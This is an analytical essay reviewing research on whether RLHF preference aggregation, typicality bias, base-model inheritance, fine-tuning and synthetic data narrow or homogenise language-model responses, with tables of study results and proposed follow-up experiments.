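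Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested their colour examples by training language models. They started with the base version of Gemma 2 2B and used a single prompt asking for a favourite colour out of red, blue and green. For each invented population, they generated 2,048 comparisons by repeatedly picking two colours and a random member of the population to choose between them. They trained one model with a reward model and PPO, and another with self-play preference optimisation, a method that approximates a maximal lottery.

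| Population | Standard RLHF | Maximal lottery method |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five people prefer blue to red | Blue nearly always | Blue nearly always |
| The same five people, with green added as an option | Red nearly always | Blue nearly always |
| Preferences form a balanced cycle | One colour every time | Each colour about a third of the time |

As the theory predicts, the new rule changed the range of responses only when preferences formed a cycle.

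The cycle result is still important because standard RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour, green, although the population as a whole favoured none. If several companies trained models on such a population's preferences, each model's range of responses would narrow, but the models wouldn't necessarily converge on the same response.

This is the most direct evidence here that changing the aggregation method can change the range of responses, but it is very limited because it comes from one small model, one prompt and three one-word answers. The two methods differ in their training algorithms as well as their voting rules. The researchers also made the KL penalty weak enough for standard RLHF to approach its extreme, which may exaggerate the difference from ordinary training. They built the cycle into the data, so the experiment can't show how often real preferences form one.

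### Changing the raters

Ali and colleagues' study has the most human data. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. Each person rated five responses on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in total. They used an uncensored model to generate the responses so that participants would see a wide range of potentially offensive text. Raters gave different scores to the same response in 85% of cases.

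The researchers first trained models on the ratings of different groups. The effects appear to be on a 0-to-1 scale. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the difference between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was 0.046. These differences were statistically significant across the seven models.

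The differences between rater groups were small compared with the effect of training. Training on all raters' toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between using women's and men's ratings. The choice of algorithm also mattered more than the choice of raters. In a separate test that trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020.

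Splitting raters into groups doesn't remove the need to aggregate their ratings. Within each group, agreement about toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A reward fitted to women's ratings still combines the views of women who disagree.

#### Keeping disagreement in the data

Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of handling several ratings of the same response. Larger reductions in toxicity are better.

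| Ratings used in training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.242 |
| The average | 0.229 |
| The majority rating | 0.158 |
| The first rater's only | 0.146 |
| Only those on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

They conclude that disagreement contains useful information that majority voting throws away. Disagreement does seem to contain useful information, but the comparison is weaker evidence about aggregation than it appears. Averaging also reduces each response's ratings to one number, and it worked almost as well as keeping them all. The majority rating may do worse because it ignores how far the other ratings are from it. If three people rate a response 1, 1 and 5, the majority rating is 1, while the average rounds to 2.

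The amount of training data also differed. With about three ratings per response, keeping them all gives roughly three times as many examples as keeping only the first. Requiring complete agreement would leave only about 260 of the 1,761 responses, which could explain the weak result at the bottom of the table. The comparison of rating scales has a similar problem. A five-point scale lowered toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 for an agree-or-disagree scale, but the researchers removed neutral ratings from the latter.

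None of these results show whether responses became more or less varied. The researchers generated responses at a temperature of 0, at which a model gives essentially the same response every time, and they scored only average toxicity and emotional awareness. Keeping every rating might even have narrowed responses the most, because removing toxic responses also reduces variety, though few people would regret that. Researchers could measure variety with fairly little compute by sampling the existing models repeatedly at a higher temperature.

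### One reward model or several?

Another way to avoid combining conflicting preferences is to fit a separate reward model to each group. Gopinadh and colleagues tested this with 60 simulated raters who made 971 comparisons of responses to 20 prompts. Twenty raters favoured concise responses, 20 detailed and 20 technical, and each followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time.

A single reward model correctly predicted 46.9% of the choices made by raters left out of the training data. The researchers then sorted raters into three clusters by the responses they had preferred and fitted a reward model to each cluster. Accuracy rose to 67.9%, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

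This result supports the modest claim that one reward can't serve people with opposing tastes, but the size of the improvement is hard to interpret. The single reward model was right less often than the 50% expected from guessing, so the three models were compared with a weak baseline. The test also included only about 15 raters. All three groups were the same size, so greater numbers can't explain why one group fared better than the others, although Gopinadh and colleagues describe the failure as a majority dominating minorities.

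The researchers didn't use the rewards to train a language model. If they had, training on separate rewards could have produced models that differed from each other without any one model giving more varied answers. For example, one model might always give short answers and another always long ones. Users as a group would see more variety, but each user would keep getting the same kind of answer.

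### When people would accept several responses

Most preference datasets record only which response people prefer, which hides cases where they would be happy with either. *Hidden Consensus* had 20 Malaysian participants mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not. The prompts covered topics discussed online in Malaysia, such as religion, language and work. The paper gives the example of the date of the country's independence. Some people may accept 1957, when Malaya became independent, and others 1963, when it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

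Three raters judged the responses to each of 107 prompts, giving 321 sets of judgements. In 70% of these sets, the rater accepted more than one response. For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by at least two of the three raters. Selecting a single winner for any of these 85 prompts would discard at least one response that most raters had accepted.

The 79% figure mostly reflects how often people accepted responses in general. They accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, or 65%. If acceptances were independent with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have two or more responses with majority support. The data therefore provide no particular evidence of distinct groups with their own favourites, though the discarded responses are no less acceptable for that.

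Ties also affect how much each response appears to lose. The first response won on 57 prompts and the third on 14, although their total acceptances were much closer (212 and 193). On 44 prompts, no response had a clear lead, so an arbitrary tie-breaking rule determined the winner. The third response's loss of four-fifths of its acceptances may therefore be partly due to that rule.

A standard reward model scores every response, so it doesn't have to discard all but the most preferred one. But information is lost when people have to choose between two responses they would accept. If 60% slightly prefer one, the comparisons don't record that nearly everyone would be content with the other, and training can make the model give the first response almost every time.

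This is a plausible way for preference data to narrow responses more than people want. But the researchers didn't train a model on these judgements, so the study can't show how much narrowing would result. A follow-up could train one model on which responses people accept and another on which they like best, then compare how varied the two models' responses are.

### How many qualities do raters reward?

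None of these experiments counted the dimensions along which trained models differ. Raters may reward so few qualities that they limit the number of dimensions, and the best available evidence on this comes from the data used to train reward models.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* looked for those qualities in seven preference datasets. For each pair of responses, it subtracted one response's embedding from the other's and passed the difference to a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes its input using a few entries from a learned list of features. Each dataset had its own list of 32 features, and an average pair used four of them. A language model then described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis" or "refuses user's request".

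These features predicted people's choices fairly well, averaging 0.672 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A reward model that could use anything in the text scored 0.766, so the features captured about two-thirds of its improvement over guessing.

That is a compact description of the data, but it doesn't mean that preferences have four dimensions, because different pairs use different features. The researchers chose 32, although longer lists barely improved the predictions. Even if 32 were the true number of qualities, it would be far too many to explain the single dominant axis that Petrova and Burden found. A limit of 32 would also have no effect in a comparison of only 24 models.

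A few features could still matter much more than the rest. In every dataset, people tended to prefer direct, relevant responses and structured formatting, which could push models from different companies towards a similar style. Other preferences conflicted between datasets. Visitors to LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots, tended to vote against refusals, while HH-RLHF annotators tended to reject responses that helped with violent or illegal requests.

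One experiment suggests that reward models can score such qualities separately. Researchers reversed the labels on 1,000 LMArena comparisons in which people had preferred a harmful response to a refusal. A reward model trained on the corrected data scored 46.2% on a safety test, up from 8.9%, while its scores in other subjects, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed about the same. If the model had only one axis, changing how it scored refusals should have changed those scores too. However, the other subjects were mostly skills, so the test doesn't show whether one value can change without affecting another.

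The same study also identified a disagreement that researchers could use to test aggregation directly. In the five-country dataset that Zhang and colleagues built, people strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs overall, but an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. Individuals differed more on this quality than on any other. If aggregation narrows responses, a model trained on everyone's choices should use lists even more often than people choose them, and a model trained only on the minority's choices should favour paragraphs. Researchers could check both predictions by counting lists and paragraphs, without an AI judge or an embedding.

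## What else could produce the same pattern?

If a model trained on everyone's choices used bulleted lists more often than people choose them, preference aggregation would be only one possible explanation. Every rater might find lists familiar and easy to read. The base model might already have favoured them, or the fine-tuning data might have come from a chatbot that uses them heavily. Part of the measured compression may also come from general capability, longer answers, and wording that any two answers to the same prompt would share.

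### A shared taste for familiar text

People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read, and may find it more truthful. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this tendency typicality bias and argues that it narrows models' responses. If every rater has the bias, training would favour conventional responses even if raters never disagreed, or if there were only one rater.

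They split the reward for a response into its usefulness and its familiarity, using its probability under the base model to measure familiarity:

r(y) = u(y) + τ · log π_ref(y)

Here u is usefulness and τ (α in the paper) is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the best possible trained model gives:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + τ/β) · exp(u(y)/β)

Without the bias, the exponent is 1, and equally useful responses keep their original proportions. If τ equals β, the exponent is 2, so a joke that was three times as likely as an equally good one becomes nine times as likely. The bias acts as a tie-breaker, so it matters most for requests with many good answers, such as jokes and stories.

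To test for the bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings and checked whether people rated the more probable response as more helpful. On average, people did, and the estimated τ was 0.57 using one large base model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's. A response's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in probability went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

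Equally correct responses can differ in quality. A clear, relevant response is probably more helpful and more predictable than a rambling one. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that text sampled to be improbable is often defective. Length could also contribute, since text becomes more predictable as a response goes on and raters often favour longer responses. The researchers fitted a single τ to the whole dataset, so the result doesn't show that each rater has the bias.

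Putting the estimate of τ directly into the formula overstates the effect of the bias on long responses, because the formula uses the probability of a whole response, while τ was estimated from the average log probability per token. For a response of N tokens, the matching exponent is 1 + τ/(Nβ). With τ = 0.57 and β = 0.1, this is 6.7 for a one-token answer but only about 1.06 for a 100-token one, roughly equivalent to lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.95. A bias of this size could make a model name the same colour nearly every time, but by this formula it would only slightly reduce the variation among paragraphs of advice.

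The bias doesn't seem to depend on human raters. In a second test, five base models gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in about 52% to 62% of pairs across four preference datasets. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of those datasets, so a single AI judge may also push models towards familiar text, even when there are no conflicting human preferences to combine. This test did not control for correctness, so response quality could explain more of the result than in the first test.

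Typicality bias could also explain why different companies' models converge, which chance majorities among each company's raters cannot. Companies train their base models on much of the same web text, so the same responses are probably typical for all of them. Preference training would then push every model towards similar responses, even if the companies' raters shared only this bias. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation on questions that divide people evenly.

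The bias should act mainly during preference-based training, but most stage-by-stage comparisons found that diversity fell more during supervised fine-tuning. An exception is a study by Liu, cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it.

Researchers could distinguish typicality bias from preference aggregation by training a separate copy of a model on each rater's judgements and another copy on all the raters' judgements combined. If typicality bias causes the compression, all the copies should settle on the same familiar responses. If aggregation causes it, the single-rater copies should differ, and the combined copy should lose responses that some of them still give.

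### Asking for several answers at once

The same paper proposes a remedy called verbalized sampling. For example, a user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. The reasoning is that a narrowed model returns the most typical response to any request, and when the request is for a range of answers, the most typical response is a range.

The researchers tested the method on about ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The table gives average diversity, which is 1 minus the mean cosine similarity, as a percentage.

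| Task | One response | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a poem | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Writing a story | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Writing a joke | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Asking for a list without probabilities achieved 59% to 89% of the improvement. Human raters judged verbalized sampling the most diverse of the three methods, but for jokes it scored only slightly higher than a plain list (3.01 versus 2.93 on a four-point scale). *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as simply asking for all the answers, or slightly worse. The probabilities therefore seem to matter less than asking for several answers together, which lets the model avoid repeating itself.

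Verbalized sampling also gives some evidence that variety survives alignment. With an ordinary prompt, diversity fell from 22.5% in the base version of Llama 3.1 70B to 5.3% in the Tülu 3 model after DPO. Verbalized sampling raised it to about 15%, two-thirds of the base model's level. But the improvement doesn't show that typicality bias caused the loss, because asking for five different answers would counteract narrowing from any cause.

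In a small, more specific test, *Verbalized Sampling* compared how often models named each US state with the state's frequency in about 900 million web documents. The probabilities that GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet gave matched the web frequencies much better than their repeated single answers or plain lists did. The models may have kept the proportions they learned in pretraining, as the theory predicts. They may also have learned as a fact that people write about California more often than Vermont.

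### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model begins as a language model. Developers replace its output layer with one that produces a single score, then train the model on people's preferences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the original model still influences the scores.

The study covered ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. Each model scored single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma models gave relatively higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", and the Llama models to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills". One developer had trained a reward model on each base with the same preference data. The Gemma version ranked variations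 of "Love" first, while the Llama version ranked variations of "Freedom" first.

The difference was moderate, and relationship words outnumbered achievement words in the average top ten for both groups. But the difference also appeared in the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to the same words after pretraining alone, so the two companies' alignment training can't be its only source.

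Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on small versions of Gemma and Llama, using identical data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Gemma and Llama models was widest at the start, narrowed, and levelled off about a third of the way through training. In runs with different amounts of data, overcoming most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both at that point.

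These results count against an explanation based only on preferences. If people's votes alone determined the reward, the same votes would produce the same reward on any base model. The aggregation formula assumes enough votes on every pair of responses, but real datasets cover a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, so a reward model has to fill in the rest from what it learned in pretraining. The base model can therefore affect the finished assistant both by supplying the initial responses and by shaping the reward that selects among them.

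Companies that use the same preference data may still produce different models if their base models differ, and companies with different raters may produce similar models if their base models learned similar values from the same web pages. Shared preferences can also cause convergence, since more preference data brought the Gemma and Llama reward models closer together.

The study is limited as evidence about chatbots because one-word answers leave out most of what a reward model does, and Christian and colleagues did not use the reward models to train language models. The reward models they trained themselves started from versions of Gemma and Llama that had already been through alignment training, so part of the inherited gap in those experiments could come from the companies' earlier preference data.

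A larger experiment could train each of several base models separately on each of several preference datasets. Pretraining is the more likely cause of convergence if the assistants that most resemble one another share a base model, and preferences are the more likely cause if they share a preference dataset. To test aggregation itself, researchers would also have to combine each dataset's judgements in more than one way.

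### Does any fine-tuning narrow a model?

Fine-tuning might compress a model regardless of what the training data contain. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, found an effect of this kind when they trained two strong open reward models on 1,000 further comparisons each. In the harmful versions, the preferred response gave bad medical or financial advice. In a harmless control, both responses gave sound medical advice and the preferred one was more polite.

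Each kind of training, including the politeness control, shrank the spread of the Llama-based model's scores on a standard benchmark by a factor of three to six. Before training, the model scored sound advice an average of 37.1 points above harmful advice. After the politeness training, the average gap was 3.0 points, although the model still scored the sound response higher about 90% of the time.

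This compression affects scores and does not necessarily make responses more alike. In the formula for the trained model, dividing every reward difference by four has the same effect as multiplying β by four. A language model trained against the compressed scores would therefore stay closer to its original variety, unless developers rescaled the rewards first. When Puri and Prakash used DPO to train two language models on the harmful comparisons, the internal representations of sound and harmful advice moved further apart, whereas in the reward models they had moved closer together.

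The result may not apply to all reward models. Both models studied came from the same developer, and nearly every version was trained only once. The training also included a small term that pulls the average reward towards zero, which may have caused some of the shrinkage.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing the diversity of models' outputs with a target. Some models were too uniform and others too varied, depending on the dataset. Supervised fine-tuning could move them towards the target from either side, which is evidence against the idea that further training always narrows a model's outputs. This also fits the OLMo 3 results, in which the loss of variety seemed to depend on the demonstrations.

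Shuffled preference labels would be a useful control. If a researcher randomly chose which response in each pair counted as preferred, the expected vote on every pair would be even, so preference aggregation should barely change the model. Any substantial narrowing would have to come from the training procedure or the choice of candidate responses.

### Few internal directions, many behaviours

Another possibility is that alignment training can move a model in only a few internal directions, whatever people prefer. This might explain why models differ along so few axes.

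Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, looked for such directions by copying activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, from the aligned version of Llama 3.2 1B into its base version. Copying just four components of one layer's activations reproduced nearly all of that layer's effect on how strongly the model favoured the responses people had preferred. The evidence is thin because it comes from one pair of small models and 80 comparisons. The paper is also inconsistent about how the aligned model was trained, describing DPO in one place and supervised fine-tuning in another.

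Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO mostly shifted the activations of Llama 2 7B's later layers in a single direction, and they report that subtracting the average shift nearly restored the original behaviour. However, their mathematics does not require a single direction. Each comparison pushes the activations towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one, so different comparisons can push in different directions. The total change is low-dimensional only if those directions cluster, for example because raters reward the same few qualities.

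There is also evidence of simple structure in models' outputs. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, consider a huge table of log probabilities. Each row is a system prompt (standing instructions such as "always answer in Spanish"), and each column is a user's prompt paired with a possible response. Earlier work had found that such tables are approximately low-rank, so a short list of numbers for each row and each column is enough to estimate every entry:

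log P(response | instructions, prompt) ≈ ψ(instructions) · φ(prompt, response)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Aden-Ali and colleagues find that the relationships among columns are roughly the same across models, and they treat fine-tuning as changing only ψ. If this is right, the same training data would push different companies' models in similar directions, so the models could converge even if raters all agreed.

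But their own experiments show how much a model can change within this structure. From one existing preference dataset, they selected the comparisons that best matched a chosen instruction, such as speaking Spanish or acting as an evil ruler, and trained other models on them with DPO. The models took on the behaviour without receiving the instruction, and some learned to answer mainly in Spanish from data that contained no Spanish. Different selections from the same people's judgements therefore produced very different assistants.

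A low-rank internal change can also affect many behaviours at once. Each prompt and response has its own φ, so one shift in ψ might make a model refuse to help with a weapon, soften a reply to a grieving user and leave a recipe unchanged. The number of directions within one model doesn't limit how many ways several models can differ, since each company could move its model in a different direction. The rank of a change also doesn't show whether behaviour has narrowed, because a shift in one direction can make the probabilities of different responses either more or less even.

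Researchers could test this explanation by training copies of one base model on groups of raters with very different tastes, then counting the axes along which the copies differ. If the number stays small however varied the groups are, the limit probably comes from the model or the training method. If it grows as researchers add raters with new tastes, the raters' preferences matter more.

### Models that learn from other models

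Developers often train models on text that other models wrote. Some of this text comes from the web, some comes from demonstrations that developers generate, and some reaches a model indirectly through an AI judge. If two companies train their models on the same chatbot's output, the models could pick up the same habits, even if neither company collects human preferences.

Aden-Ali and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that shows how easily a preference can pass between models. Researchers trained a model to prefer owls, then had it generate seemingly random numbers. A second copy of the same starting model, trained on those numbers alone, also came to prefer owls. Filtering out obvious references to a habit may therefore not stop it from spreading. But the researchers had introduced this preference deliberately, and both models came from the same starting model, so the experiment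 doesn't show how much models from different companies influence one another.

Fiction offers a more natural case, as models often write about a character called Elias, sometimes as the keeper of a lighthouse. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) traces this motif back to training data, and describes itself as the first study to do so for a specific repeated output. However, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* notes that Gemma favours the name Elara, while some other models favour Elias. Shared training data could explain why several models use Elias, but it hasn't made all models favour the same name.

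#### Repeated selection

Narrowing could build up over generations if developers keep training models on the responses that people liked best. Suppose a model gives response A with probability q, and a share p of raters prefers A to B. Developers repeatedly sample two responses, keep the one that a random rater prefers, and train the next model to imitate what they kept. If both samples are the same, they keep that response. The next model gives A with probability:

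q′ = q + q(1 − q)(2p − 1)

If 60% of raters prefer A and the first model gives A half the time, the second model gives A 55% of the time. The share rises to about 74% after five rounds and 89% after ten, and it approaches 100% with further rounds. No single round exaggerates the majority's preference, since the second model gives A less often than raters choose it.

Fresh human text can stop this process. If a fifth of the training data in every round came from people who gave A and B equally often, the share would settle at about 68%. Without fresh text, variety can disappear even without selection. An idea that appears in 1% of responses has about a 61% chance of being absent from a random sample of 50. If it is absent, a model trained only on that sample has no example of it to learn from.

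Repeated selection only partly competes with preference aggregation as an explanation, because both turn a small majority into a near-certainty. But repeated selection does so through imitation, which could make the effect look like a result of supervised fine-tuning. Random loss is a true alternative, but it would make models converge only if they learned from the same samples.

AI judges could strengthen the cycle. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites evidence that judges favour text they find easy to predict. However, the paper itself found that alignment training made a model's writing more predictable but barely increased the model's preference for such writing when it acted as a judge. A new generation of judges therefore need not have a much stronger bias than the last, although even a constant bias would add up over many rounds.

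#### What secrecy prevents

If shared synthetic data causes convergence, models should resemble one another in proportion to how much of their training text has a common source. Checking this prediction requires knowing which documents, demonstrations and AI judges each company used.

Companies rarely disclose the training data for their commercial models. *Verbalized Sampling* had to use a public web collection as a stand-in for the pretraining data of GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether two commercial models produce the same metaphor because they learned it from the same books, because one was trained on the other's output, or because both companies' raters liked it.

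Open models allow a more direct test. Researchers could fine-tune copies of several base models on human demonstrations, one chatbot's responses, or responses from several chatbots, keeping the prompts and number of examples the same. They could then measure how similar the copies are before any preference-based training. If the copies trained on one chatbot's responses already agree as closely as commercial models do, preference aggregation within each company would not be needed to explain the convergence.
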